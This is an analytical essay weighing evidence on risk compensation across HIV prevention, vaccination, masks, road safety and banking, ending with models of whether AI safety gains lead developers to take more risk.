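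Even if the estimate is right, it may not show that people became less careful. Lakdawalla and colleagues attribute the rise in sexual activity to better health and longer survival. A man who recovers from AIDS may start dating again while worrying as much as before about infecting others. His partners would still face the extra exposure, but warning him against feeling too safe would do little to reduce it.

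Reviews of condom use found less evidence of offsetting. *Modelling the Impact of Antiretroviral Therapy on the Epidemic of HIV* cites a review of 25 studies in which people on treatment had 0.92 times the odds of unprotected sex of untreated people (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.31). Risky behaviour rose among some men who have sex with men in rich countries but fell sharply in Uganda and South Africa. *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of HAART on HIV transmission*, which covers only men who have sex with men, found an odds ratio of 1.09 (0.90 to 1.34), though results varied widely between studies. These reviews don't directly contradict the Medicaid result, since people can have more partners without changing how often they use condoms. But most people who had lost their fear of passing on HIV would probably use condoms less, and the reviews found no general sign of that.

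The harm from extra partners depends on how much treatment lowers the chance of passing on the virus. Doubling the number of partners cancels the gain if treatment halves that chance, but leaves only a fifth of the original yearly risk if treatment lowers it by 90%. Treated people also live longer. With twice the partners per year for three times as many years, a person would have six times the exposures, and treatment would need to lower the chance of transmission by 83% to keep the lifetime total from rising. Modern treatment exceeds that by far, because people whose virus stays undetectable don't transmit HIV through sex. The behaviour that Lakdawalla and colleagues describe would now spread very little HIV, though it could still spread syphilis and gonorrhoea.

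### The diaphragm trial

The largest fall in protective behaviour in a randomised trial of HIV prevention occurred in a trial of the diaphragm, a rubber cap that a woman places over her cervix before sex. Researchers hoped it would protect women whose partners refused condoms. Padian, van der Straten and colleagues (2007), in *Diaphragm and lubricant gel + Condom for prevention of HIV acquisition*, randomly assigned about 5,000 women in South Africa and Zimbabwe to receive either a diaphragm, gel and condoms or condoms alone. Counsellors told every woman to use a condom every time she had sex, and told those with diaphragms that nobody knew whether the device prevented HIV. UCSF (2007), the university that led the trial, reports the infection counts.

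| | Diaphragm group | Condom-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Used a condom at last sex (average over visits) | 53.5% | 85.1% |
| Used a diaphragm at last sex | 73% | 0.15% |
| New HIV infections | 158 | 151 |
| HIV infections per 100 woman-years | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| First pregnancies per 100 woman-years | 13.1 | 13.2 |

Women with diaphragms reported using condoms far less than the control group, yet their HIV risk was only 1.05 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.32. Rosenblum, Jewell and colleagues (2007) point out in *Detailed Version*, a technical report on the trial, that this result could mean either that the diaphragm gave no protection or that it gave some, which the fall in condom use cancelled out.

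Given the condom figures, if condoms prevent 90% of infections when used and the diaphragm gave no protection, women in the diaphragm group should have had about 2.2 times the control group's HIV risk. The upper end of the confidence interval is well below that. To bring the ratio down to 1.05, the diaphragm would have had to cut HIV risk by about half across the whole group, even though many women often didn't use it.

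Alternatively, women in the control group may have exaggerated their condom use. Padian and colleagues consider this just as plausible. The high HIV rate supports it, since about 4% of women in that group caught the virus each year despite reporting condom use at 85% of visits. The equal pregnancy rates also fit a smaller gap in condom use than the women reported, but many women used hormonal contraception, and the diaphragm itself might have prevented some pregnancies.

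Exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Within the diaphragm group, where all the women had heard the same advice, those who wore the diaphragm the last time they had sex had 0.57 times the odds of having also used a condom, compared with those who didn't wear it. *Change in condom and other barrier method use* (van der Straten, Cheng and Minnis, 2010) examined 801 of the Zimbabwean women. In the diaphragm group, reported condom use fell from 68% at enrolment to 37% at the first three-monthly visit, then climbed back to 65% after two years. In the control group, it rose from 74% to 87% and stayed there. The early gap therefore didn't arise only because the controls became more careful, as it may have in the Kisumu circumcision trial.

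But these women seem to have replaced condoms with diaphragms rather than decided to take more risk. After two years, 96% of the diaphragm group and 87% of the control group had used a condom or a diaphragm the last time they had sex. Rosenblum and colleagues report that the number of other partners and the frequency of sex differed by less than 5% between the two arms of the full trial. Padian and colleagues suggest that some women disliked using two devices at once, and that men who knew about the diaphragm may have been less willing to wear a condom. Either reason could have led a couple to stop using condoms without feeling any safer.

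Substitution of this kind can still harm a woman if the new device protects her less well than the old one, and she may have no way of knowing whether it does. The trial shows that women relied on the diaphragm despite repeated warnings that its protection was unproven. It can't measure the size of an offset, because that requires knowing how well the diaphragm works. At the levels of use women reported, a trial of this design would have had less than a 25% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in infections.

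### Cars, sports gear and banks

The most famous report of a complete offset is Sam Peltzman's claim about car safety rules. He argued that drivers in safer cars drove faster to save time, and that the added deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had inferred this from national trends in deaths and economic conditions, using assumptions that the evidence didn't support. Other data showed that the standards reduced deaths. Robertson later reported that cars built to the rules were also less likely to hit other people, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

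Results for sports gear are mixed, and the effects are mostly small. Systematic reviews quoted in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* found little or no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists, skiers or snowboarders take more risks. However, a French trial by Messiah and colleagues (2012) found that men cycled 2.4 km/h faster with a helmet, while women rode no faster. The researchers thought the extra speed was unlikely to cancel the helmet's protection.

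The evidence of a harmful response is stronger in banking. Deposit insurance repays savers when a bank fails, so they have less reason to avoid a bank that makes risky loans. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. However, the countries also differed in many other ways. Later research found that generous insurance was associated with riskier banks before the 2008 financial crisis but with greater stability once it had begun.

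### Should researchers abandon the idea?

In 2016, the injury researcher Pless wrote that risk compensation theory "is a dead horse that no longer needs to be beaten". Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau quoted this line in a 2020 *BMJ* analysis and added that the horse now needed burying. They feared that the theory did more harm than risk compensation itself, because opponents could use it to delay safety measures that worked.

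One of their arguments is that road crashes and deaths have fallen for decades while cars and roads became safer. This is good evidence against risk homeostasis, which could explain the decline only if people had accepted less and less risk over the same period. But it is weak evidence on whether drivers offset part of the benefit, because deaths could still have fallen steadily and by a large amount if they did. For example, if better engineering alone would have cut deaths by 60% and they fell by 50%, drivers would have offset a sixth of the benefit.

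Mantzari and colleagues also argue that researchers tend to find risk compensation in observational studies, which are more open to bias, and not in experiments. They cite PrEP, for which a review of observational studies reported some evidence of compensation, but a later review of randomised trials found no significant difference in STIs.

| Infection | Trials | Risk on PrEP relative to placebo or no PrEP | 95% interval |
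|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 4 | 1.08 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Gonorrhoea | 5 | 1.07 | 0.82 to 1.39 |
| Chlamydia | 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 to 1.18 |
| Any bacterial STI | 2 | 1.14 | 0.97 to 1.34 |

Self-selection can create a false appearance of risk compensation, as it did when men who already had many partners sought PrEP. A placebo-controlled trial avoids self-selection but still can't reveal the effect. In a Nigerian trial of a vaginal gel, *SAVVY Vaginal Gel (C31G) for Prevention of HIV Infection*, women reported using condoms for 87% of sex acts in both the active and the placebo group. But every woman had a gel that, as far as she knew, might protect her, so the trial couldn't show how women would have behaved without one. Its equal rates are therefore not evidence against the 32-point gap found in the diaphragm trial.

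Adding blinded placebo trials to a review pulls the average towards no effect. Suppose PrEP raises STIs by 30% among people who know they are taking it. If the blinded trials show no difference and carry three-quarters of the weight in a pooled estimate, the combined ratio will be only about 1.07. The PrEP review included both kinds of comparison, so its averages can't be used to estimate how much behaviour changed among people who knew they were protected.

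Randomised trials in which participants know which intervention they received are the fair test of the risk compensation argument, and their results are mixed. The circumcision trials and the Dakar PrEP trial found little or no sign of compensation. PROUD found more condomless sex with many partners among men on PrEP, and the diaphragm trial found a large reported fall in condom use. The Kampala condom trial counts as a randomised trial only with a reservation, because it randomised just two communities.

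Leonard Evans's review of drivers' responses describes a similar test in road safety, which randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Engineers expected the brakes to prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes if drivers didn't change their behaviour. Some types of crash became less common, but others increased, and the total hardly changed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice. Evans still thought the brakes reduced harm overall, because the crashes they appeared to cause were less severe than those they prevented.

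Some of the most dramatic findings come from weaker comparisons, as Mantzari and colleagues would expect. Evans also cites a five-year American study in which drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on painted crosswalks as on unmarked ones, after adjusting for the number of people crossing. He calls this clear evidence that a change meant to improve safety made people much less safe, and suggests that the paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security. But cities don't choose which crosswalks to paint at random, and adjusting for the number of pedestrians doesn't account for faster traffic or for older and younger people choosing the marked crossings.

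The *BMJ* analysis itself acknowledges that people may offset part of a measure's benefit under some conditions. The subject is still worth studying, because even a partial offset can affect whether a programme is worth its cost. There is a better case for dropping the term "risk compensation". Evans preferred "human behavior feedback", partly because people sometimes respond to a safety measure by becoming more careful, and partly because "risk compensation" assumes a cause before anyone has shown one. In the diaphragm trial, for example, women may have given up condoms for several reasons.

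### Face masks, hand washing and distance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks could give people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect hand hygiene. Mantzari and colleagues then found six randomised trials of masks against respiratory infections that also recorded hand washing, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents in Mecca. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of the trials, and in two of them the people given masks reported washing their hands more.

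Participants in these trials knew whether they were wearing a mask, unlike people in a placebo trial, so the trials could have detected compensation. But only three included a group that received masks without soap or sanitiser. The other three gave people masks and hand-washing supplies together, with instructions to use them, which would hide any tendency to wash less. None of the six set out to study compensation, and two relied entirely on participants' own reports.

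Hand washing may also be the wrong behaviour to examine. A mask blocks droplets and particles in the air, so someone who trusts it has more reason to stand closer to others than to stop washing their hands. Mantzari and colleagues found no trials that measured whether mask wearers kept their distance.

*Risk compensation during COVID-19* (Luckman, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in Britain that tested whether masks affect how close people are willing to get to a stranger. Participants saw drawings of a stranger at places such as a bus stop or a supermarket and placed a figure representing themselves as close as they would be willing to get. The researchers varied who wore a mask. In the first experiment, with 373 people in the analysis, participants chose an average distance of 1.98 metres when they were masked and 2.26 metres when they weren't. They also placed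 themselves closer when the stranger wore a mask.

As the theory predicts, wearing a mask had a larger effect on participants who thought masks protected the wearer well from the virus. They came 38 centimetres closer when masked, compared with 21 centimetres for those who doubted it. The second experiment, with 357 people, found the same pattern, and a smaller response to wearing a mask among people over 65. The researchers randomised the order of the scenes but not people's beliefs, so believers may have differed from doubters in other ways.

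If a measure gives only weak protection, standing 28 centimetres closer could offset a substantial part of its benefit. In Kacelnik and Kacelnik's invented example, a mask gives 30% protection. If risk is inversely proportional to distance, moving from 2.26 to 1.98 metres would offset about a third of that benefit. If risk rises with the inverse square of distance, the offset is about 70%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real masks.

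It isn't clear that people actually move closer when masks are worn. Clicking on a drawing has no consequences and involves no stranger who might step back, and comparing masked and unmasked scenes may lead people to think the distance should differ. Field studies in Germany and Italy found that people stood further away from someone wearing a mask, apparently in part because they assumed the wearer wanted more space. Later field studies have had conflicting results. Most importantly, the German and Italian studies measured how people reacted to someone else's mask, whereas the worry is that masks give their wearers a false sense of security.

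## What separates the cases with little offset from those with more?

Protection seems to make people take more risks mainly when fear of the harm it prevents had been holding them back and they have little other reason to be careful. This describes many gay and bisexual men on PrEP much better than schoolgirls vaccinated against HPV. How much of the benefit people then lose depends largely on how well the measure works. These explanations are all hypotheses, because there are only about eight cases to compare, the cases differ in many ways at once, and every explanation we can test against them has exceptions.

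### No change, or too little change to matter?

The offset can be small either because people behave as they did before or because the measure protects them so well that riskier behaviour hardly reduces its benefit.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Little or no detectable change in behaviour | HPV vaccination; PrEP among sex workers in Benin and Dakar; most circumcision studies; school condom programmes, judged by how many students had sex |
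| More risk, but too little to cancel the benefit | PrEP among gay and bisexual men; circumcision in Orange Farm, where men had more sexual contacts; French men who cycled faster in helmets |
| More risk, perhaps enough to cancel the benefit | Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis, judged by the number of crashes; early HIV treatment, if the Medicaid estimate is right; condom workshops in Kampala |
| Less condom use, with an unknown effect on safety | The diaphragm |

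The top row is the least certain, because a study can miss a change that happened. The large HPV studies, for example, could not rule out a modest rise in pregnancies or other infections.

A forecast from 2007 shows why the distinction matters. Before anyone had tested whether PrEP worked in people, Eaton and Kalichman thought riskier behaviour "particularly likely" among its users and expected no new HIV prevention technology to give more than about 60% protection. They were broadly right about the behaviour of gay men, but they underestimated the drug. At 60% protection, the fall in condom use at the Madrid clinic would have offset nearly two-thirds of the benefit, whereas it offset about 1% for people who take the pills reliably.

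The two kinds of success also differ in how easily they could fail. Where behaviour changed too little to matter, the benefit is safe as long as the protection stays high and people keep using it, even if they take even more risks. The cases where behaviour did not change depend on what people believed and wanted at the time, which can change. However, unchanged behaviour causes no spillover harm.

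### Hedlund's four conditions

The four conditions that Giguère and colleagues applied in Benin come from Hedlund. To compensate, people must notice the protection, feel safer because of it, have something to gain from taking more risk and be free to change their behaviour. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, calls these conditions Hedlund's "compensation index" and adds that people are especially likely to respond to a measure they can feel working, such as better brakes.

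The motive condition separates this account from risk homeostasis. Underhill explains in *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking* that people take more risks to gain something they value, not just to keep their total risk constant. For PrEP users, that may be pleasure or a closer relationship. Underhill therefore argues that someone may be better off with part of the protection and more of what they enjoy than with all of the protection.

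Hedlund treats all four conditions as necessary, so a rise in risk-taking where one was missing would refute the account. If all four were met and risk-taking did not rise, that would show only that the conditions are not sufficient. Bjoernskau's *Hypotheses on risk compensation* likewise says that drivers' motives are necessary for a change in behaviour but do not guarantee one.

Visibility can't explain the differences between the cases, because people noticed every measure. The belief condition is easier to test, since how protected people are sometimes differs from how protected they feel. In a trial in Côte d'Ivoire, some people with HIV started treatment early, which made them much less likely to infect a partner, but until 2012 the staff gave them no specific information about this effect. *Decrease in sexual risk behaviours after early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* reports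 that risky sex fell by similar amounts whether or not people had started early. Some participants may have heard about the effect elsewhere, but the result is what Hedlund's account predicts for people who don't know they have become safer to others.

*Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* found signs of riskier behaviour among women in Cape Town who had learned that circumcision protects men against HIV. Circumcision gives women little direct protection, so they seem to have responded to a belief about protection rather than to protection itself. The sample was small, and the researchers did not know whether the women had changed their behaviour before or after they heard the news.

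Feeling safer is not enough by itself to make people take more risks. Brewer's *Will HPV vaccination cause sexual disinhibition?* describes an 18-month study of adults who could choose a vaccine against tick-borne Lyme disease. The vaccine gave roughly 70% to 80% protection, and those who had it felt much less at risk. Yet they clearly relaxed only one of five other precautions, wearing light-coloured clothes to make ticks easier to spot, and they relaxed that one only slightly. They had been unusually careful before vaccination, and afterwards dressed much like unvaccinated people. Their lower sense of risk did not explain even this small change. In Kenya's Nyanza province, too, newly circumcised men felt safer but mostly took no more sexual risks than other men.

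The sex workers in Dakar are the hardest case for the motive condition, because they were free to have sex without a condom and could have charged clients more for it. Giguère and colleagues point out that sex workers in Benin find it difficult to persuade clients to use condoms, so giving up condoms would have been easy. Condom use did not detectably fall in either place, even though the sex workers had a motive and the freedom to act on it.

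The account could still hold if, as Giguère and colleagues said, the women did not feel safe enough or did not want the extra risk on balance. At the start of the Benin study, 81% thought HIV infection unlikely for someone on PrEP, but many then missed pills. This explanation is reasonable, but Underhill had already judged in 2013 that prescription drugs as a class meet all four conditions. If researchers can decide whether a condition held after seeing the result, the conditions can fit almost any result. They are useful for prediction only if someone measures beliefs and motives beforehand.

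### Further conditions, and how each could be wrong

Hedlund's conditions leave out several differences between the cases, so the table adds five candidates. It states each of the nine as a necessary condition for a rise in risk-taking, so a rise without that condition would count against it. The last column also lists cases where the condition held but people did not take more risk.

| Risk-taking rises only if… | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
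|---|---|---|
| people notice the protection | No real test, because people noticed every measure | None |
| they feel safer | PrEP users in Benin who missed pills showed no rise | Newly circumcised men in Nyanza felt safer but mostly took no more risk |
| they have a motive | Gay men on PrEP could enjoy sex without condoms | Sex workers in Dakar could earn more without condoms but kept using them |
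| they are able to | Munich taxi drivers could take less care on snow | Most circumcised men could have given up condoms but did not |
| fear of this harm had restrained them | Many gay men had strict rules for avoiding HIV; few girls abstain for fear of cervical cancer | Men in the circumcision trials had good reason to fear HIV but changed little |
| they had room to take more risk | In Madrid, most PrEP users had been using condoms more than half the time | Many vaccinated girls had not yet had sex and had plenty of room |
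| no other harm gave reason for caution | Sex workers still had to avoid pregnancy and other infections | Gay men on PrEP still faced syphilis and gonorrhoea |
| they had little counselling or testing | Circumcised men in the trials had a great deal of both | PrEP users and women with diaphragms had regular counselling and still used condoms less |
| the harm would come soon | Drivers can crash today; HPV causes cancer decades later | HIV takes years to cause serious illness, but some PrEP users relaxed |

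A condition may match most of these cases by chance. If none of the nine conditions affected behaviour, and each was as likely as not to match any one of eight cases, the chance that at least one would match seven or more is about 27%. The real risk of a misleading match is higher, because researchers proposed some of these conditions after they knew how several of the cases had turned out.

The restraint condition has the best support, partly because traffic researchers reached it independently. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid lists six hypotheses from the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik, who adapted them from earlier work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen. One is that people relax when a measure removes a danger they had already adapted to. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when engineers widen it. Similarly, a man who used condoms to avoid HIV has a precaution to give up when he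 starts PrEP, while a twelve-year-old girl who has never thought about cervical cancer has none to give up when she gets the HPV vaccine.

Brewer made a similar argument about HPV before the large studies appeared. For vaccination to change a girl's sexual behaviour as critics feared, she would have to connect sex with HPV and HPV with cancer, and people find those links hard to believe. She would also have to be avoiding sex because of the danger, but Brewer thinks the expected benefits of sex and the behaviour of friends influence teenagers much more.

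Surveys of why teenagers avoid sex only partially support this. *Perceptions about sexual abstinence and knowledge of HIV/AIDS prevention among in-school adolescents* placed each abstinent Nigerian student's answer in a single category. About 33% said they were too young or not interested, and 24% feared HIV, other infections or pregnancy. In a Kenyan survey that allowed multiple reasons, 56% of abstaining boys and 51% of abstaining girls cited fear of HIV (*Early Sexual Debut and the Associated Factors among School Going Adolescents*). The Kenyan researchers took this to mean that HIV does not seem to deter first sex, but a reason given by about half of the abstaining students is not negligible.

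If those fears kept teenagers from having sex, condoms, which reduce the risk of both HIV and pregnancy, should have had a larger effect than the HPV vaccine. The American school surveys found no clear rise in the number of students having sex. So either fear matters less than some teenagers say, or they did not trust condoms enough to stop being afraid. Either explanation makes the restraint condition less useful for predicting behaviour from survey answers.

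People's room to take more risk matters mostly as a limit on how much of a safety gain they can offset. A man who never uses condoms can't use them less, so PrEP can hardly make him riskier in that respect. But being able to take more risk doesn't make people want to. Even men with little room to increase their risk can still increase it somewhat, as a minority in PROUD apparently did.

Remaining dangers explain why sex workers might keep using condoms, but not why gay men on PrEP stopped. The risk of pregnancy may account for some of the difference, since it gives many women a reason to use condoms and does not apply to gay men. Gay men may also see gonorrhoea and syphilis as curable nuisances. If so, the offset depends on how much people mind the dangers that remain, and the condition cannot predict anything without a measure of that.

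Counselling does not explain the difference across all cases, because women in the diaphragm trial heard repeated advice to use condoms and many stopped using them anyway. It may still reduce risk compensation in some cases.

The delay before a harm appears could explain the difference between HPV vaccination and brakes, but it doesn't fit HIV as well. Immediate feedback from the measure itself may matter more, since drivers feel the brakes grip at every stop but nobody feels a vaccine working. The time between getting protection and needing it could also matter. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* suggests that when different situations prompt two protective habits, one need not affect the other. Getting vaccinated by a school nurse at twelve and deciding whether to use a condom at sixteen are very different situations.

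Road researchers have also proposed that people respond more to measures that prevent crashes than to those that make crashes less harmful. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, Sagberg and colleagues found that drivers compensated more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. The evidence on seat belts, which make crashes less harmful, fits this idea less well. After Britain made them compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. The researchers, Harvey and Durbin, did not rule out other causes. The idea can't explain differences among the four sexual-health measures, because all of them work mainly by making infection less likely.

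Eaton and Kalichman expected compensation where people use protection before exposure and with little personal burden. Compensation did not appear with emergency HIV drugs, which people take after a possible exposure and which can have unpleasant side effects. One user told researchers that three big bottles of tablets "makes you think twice about doing anything risky". PrEP among gay men fits the prediction. Because the prediction came first, this counts for more than an explanation made afterwards. HPV vaccination doesn't fit, because girls in school programmes got the vaccine free and years in advance, yet their behaviour hardly changed.

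People may even become more careful if they choose their own protection. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study in which delivery drivers who had chosen their safety target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. They add that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who chose to wear masks outdoors also kept further away from others, though this could simply be because cautious people do both. Choice also doesn't explain the sexual-health cases well, since many gay men who chose PrEP then used condoms less.

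### How strongly do people respond to perceived HIV risk?

Economists have tried to measure how much people change their behaviour when HIV seems more or less dangerous. If most people change little, small offsets need no special explanation. A World Bank blog post by the economist Jason Kerwin cites Emily Oster's finding that rising HIV rates barely changed sexual behaviour in Africa. In Malawi, where more than one adult in ten had the virus, people used condoms in only 12% of sex acts.

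Experiments in Malawi have found clearer responses. In one, researchers randomly gave people incentives to collect their HIV test results. *Learning from Others' HIV Testing* reports that as more people in a community learned their results, others concluded that AIDS was causing fewer deaths than they had thought. Condom use then fell significantly, though the number of people with several partners did not clearly rise.

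In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2022) tested what happens when people learn that HIV is much harder to catch than they had believed. People in the control group put the chance of infection from one unprotected act with an infected partner at 74% on average, but the true figure is about 0.1%. In half of the 70 villages, interviewers explained that about 10% of people who regularly have unprotected sex with an infected partner catch HIV in a year. One to four months later, perceived risk in those villages was about half that in the others.

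People who were not extremely frightened at the start responded roughly as risk compensation predicts. Sex acts in the past week rose by an average of 15% among the nine-tenths of participants with lower initial beliefs about the risk, but fell by 49% among the most frightened tenth. A simple average of the ten groups gives a rise of about 9%, which hides the large fall in the most frightened group.

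Kerwin calls the response of the most frightened people fatalism. Someone who believes that infection is almost certain may think they already have HIV, or soon will, and so see no point in taking care. If each act carries a perceived risk x, the perceived chance of having caught HIV after n acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

One more act then raises that chance by x(1 − x)ⁿ. For a person with four past exposures, the increase is about 8 percentage points if x is 20%, but less than a hundredth of a point if x is 90%. Lowering their belief from 90% to 20% gives them far more reason to avoid the next act. In Kerwin's model, the response to news about risk reverses at a belief of 63% for someone with one unavoidable exposure and 22% for someone with four.

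The evidence for fatalism is good but not conclusive. The fall among the most frightened people remains statistically significant after a correction for testing ten groups, and it was larger among those who had been more sexually active, as the model predicts. Kerwin also cites a study by Gong in which people who had strongly suspected they had HIV cut risky sex by 59% after learning that they did not have it.

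But the reversal in Malawi came at a belief above 80%, much higher than the model suggests, and it depended more on how common people thought HIV was than on how easily they thought it spread. The registry entry, *Testing for Fatalism* (Kerwin, 2020), dates from eight years after the trial, so it does not guard against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. However, Kerwin had already used the same measures in a paper based on another part of Malawi.

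Other observers did not find Malawians fatalistic. The sociologist Susan Watkins had people record everyday conversations about AIDS in journals, and according to the Population Reference Bureau, those conversations were full of ideas about how to avoid infection. This is consistent with Kerwin's result if fatalism affects only a small, very frightened minority.

Fatalism could explain why protection sometimes seems to make people more careful, as in the reanalysis of the Kisumu circumcision trial. But it applies only to lasting harms that people may already have without knowing it, so it could not explain much about anti-lock brakes or gonorrhoea. Drivers know whether they have crashed, and gonorrhoea can be cured.

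The Malawi results also suggest how strength of protection might separate circumcision from PrEP. Suppose that exposure rises by a fixed percentage for each percentage fall in perceived risk. Economists call the size of this response an elasticity, written here as ε. If people judge their protection correctly, then:

remaining risk = (1 − e)^(1 − ε)

An ε of 0 means behaviour doesn't change, and an ε of 1 means the offset is complete, as in risk homeostasis. Among Kerwin's less frightened participants, perceived risk fell by about half and sex rose by about 15%, which implies an ε of roughly 0.2.

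| Protection (e) | Rise in exposure if ε = 0.2 | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 17% |
| 60% | 20% | 13% |
| 86% | 48% | 8% |
| 99% | 151% | 1.5% |

The most protective measures change behaviour the most but have the smallest offset. They also increase exposure the most to risks they don't cover.

Results from Orange Farm and Madrid fit this pattern. Men in Orange Farm had about 18% more sexual contacts after circumcision, which gives 60% protection, and this implies an ε of 0.18. The fall in condom use in Madrid implies an ε of about 0.15, if users thought PrEP was 99% effective. Gay men on PrEP may therefore have changed their behavior more than circumcised men because they gained more protection, not because they were more inclined to compensate.

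This explanation is incomplete. Orange Farm and Madrid are not typical, since Orange Farm had the clearest rise of the three circumcision trials and Madrid had one of the steepest falls in condom use among PrEP programmes. HPV vaccination and PrEP among sex workers show less change than one would expect from the table.

People also respond very differently. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, an earlier draft by Kerwin (2018), put the figure at 2.3 for people with the lowest initial beliefs about the risk, which would more than cancel any protection, and at −2.9 for those with the highest, who became more careful as perceived risk fell. The 2.3 is probably fragile, because people who already thought the risk was low had little to learn, and dividing by a small change in belief can produce a large number.

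### Do the cases differ, or only the studies?

Much of the apparent contrast could come from differences in how researchers studied each measure. They judged HPV vaccination mainly by infections and pregnancies in medical records, and PrEP partly by asking people detailed questions about condoms and partners.

HPV vaccination and PrEP look much more alike when judged by the same outcome. The odds ratio for STIs was 1.05 in the American insurance records and 1.07 in PROUD, with similarly wide confidence intervals, so these two results can't show which measure changed behaviour more. If researchers had asked only whether men on PrEP had any condomless sex, they would also have found little change. The Dutch survey, which asked girls detailed questions about condoms, did find that vaccinated girls used them less with steady partners.

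The choice of measure can even reverse the direction of a result. *Impact of universal testing and treatment on sexual risk behaviour* cites an analysis of surveys from 18 countries in years when HIV treatment was spreading quickly. More people reported using condoms, which suggests growing caution, but more also reported having several partners, which suggests growing risk.

Study methods probably don't explain all of the difference. Nobody has reported a fall in condom use among vaccinated girls nearly as large as the one at the Madrid clinic. Some men in PROUD told interviewers that they had relaxed their rules because of PrEP. Results differ even among randomised trials in which people knew what they had received, most sharply between those of circumcision and the diaphragm.

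The more serious problem is that each measure went to a different group of people. *Risk compensation and STI incidence in PrEP programmes* points out that most research on risk compensation with PrEP concerns gay and bisexual men in rich countries. The circumcision trials enrolled African men, most of whom had sex with women, and the HPV studies followed teenage girls. Apparent differences in offset between the measures could therefore be due to differences between these groups.

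PrEP is the only one of the four measures that researchers have studied closely in two very different groups. Gay men in Europe reduced their condom use, but sex workers in West Africa apparently did not. This suggests that people's circumstances matter at least as much as the measure itself. But Toh and colleagues followed the women in Dakar for only a few months, soon after PrEP became widely available there. If sex workers there use condoms less as they come to trust the pills, timing would explain part of the difference between the two groups.

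Underhill argues that a proper trial would randomise what people believe about their protection, much as the circumcision experiment in Malawi did, but no one has done this for all four measures. In a simpler study, researchers could ask people what makes them careful before they receive any protection. If the restraint condition is right, those who name the harm the measure prevents should relax the most, whether they get a vaccine, a pill or an operation. If they relax no more than the others, the leading explanation for the difference between HPV vaccination and PrEP is wrong.

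## Would safer AI lead developers and users to take more risk?

Safer AI would probably lead some developers to build and release powerful systems sooner, and some users to check AI's work less. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of the safety gain this would offset, because there is no randomised comparison for AI like the one in PROUD. But AI developers meet the conditions for risk compensation much better than a twelve-year-old vaccinated against HPV does. Developers know when their systems have become safer, earn money by releasing them and largely decide when to do so.

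A safety gain in AI is a technique or finding that lowers the chance or size of harm from a given use of a system. Developers and users can respond to it by developing faster, releasing more widely or checking less. If a filter stops a chatbot from helping people make weapons, the developer may release the chatbot to the public instead of to a few hundred vetted scientists. If a coding agent rarely makes mistakes, programmers may stop reading its code. Both decisions may be reasonable, but they increase exposure to whatever danger remains.

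### What do models of AI competition predict?

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asked whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, gives a hypothetical example in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with human values without losing much performance, and every company learns the method. A few years later, companies deploy systems that are as risky as before.

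In the model, this happens because companies trade off safety against performance. After the breakthrough, a company can keep its system's performance the same and benefit from the extra safety, or it can increase performance and accept more risk, because a more capable system earns more if nothing goes wrong. Its rivals have the same choice, and a company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't, so competition can eliminate the whole safety gain.

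An invented example shows that this can happen even without a rival. A developer chooses a capability level c, and the chance of disaster is c/s, where a higher s means better safety technology. If all goes well, the developer earns c from the new system and b from its existing business. A disaster destroys both. The expected profit is:

(c + b)(1 − c/s)

This is highest when c = (s − b)/2, which makes the chance of disaster 1/2 − b/(2s). For any developer with an existing business to lose, that chance rises as safety technology improves, until the developer reaches the highest capability it can build, set here at 8.

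| Safety technology (s) | Risk chosen by a developer with a business to lose (b = 5) | Risk chosen by a developer with nothing to lose (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% (capability 2.5) | 50% (capability 5) |
| 20 | 37.5% (capability 7.5) | 40% (capability 8) |
| 40 | 20% (capability 8) | 20% (capability 8) |
| 80 | 10% (capability 8) | 10% (capability 8) |

The first doubling of safety makes the careful developer more dangerous, because that developer had been holding back and now has less reason to. It makes the reckless developer less dangerous, because that developer soon has no more capability to add. Modeling Cooperation draws a similar conclusion from the competition model. Safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the "performance boundary", where more performance would cost too much. If companies are somewhat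 careful, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest improvements are sure to reduce risk.

In the competition model, a safety gain raises total risk above its original level only if the gain applies at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine which company wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The invented example also assumes that the gain applies at every level, since a higher s makes each capability level safer in the same proportion. A filter that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones gives a developer much less reason to build the stronger ones.

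In a newer model, the danger arises through a different mechanism. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid that risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

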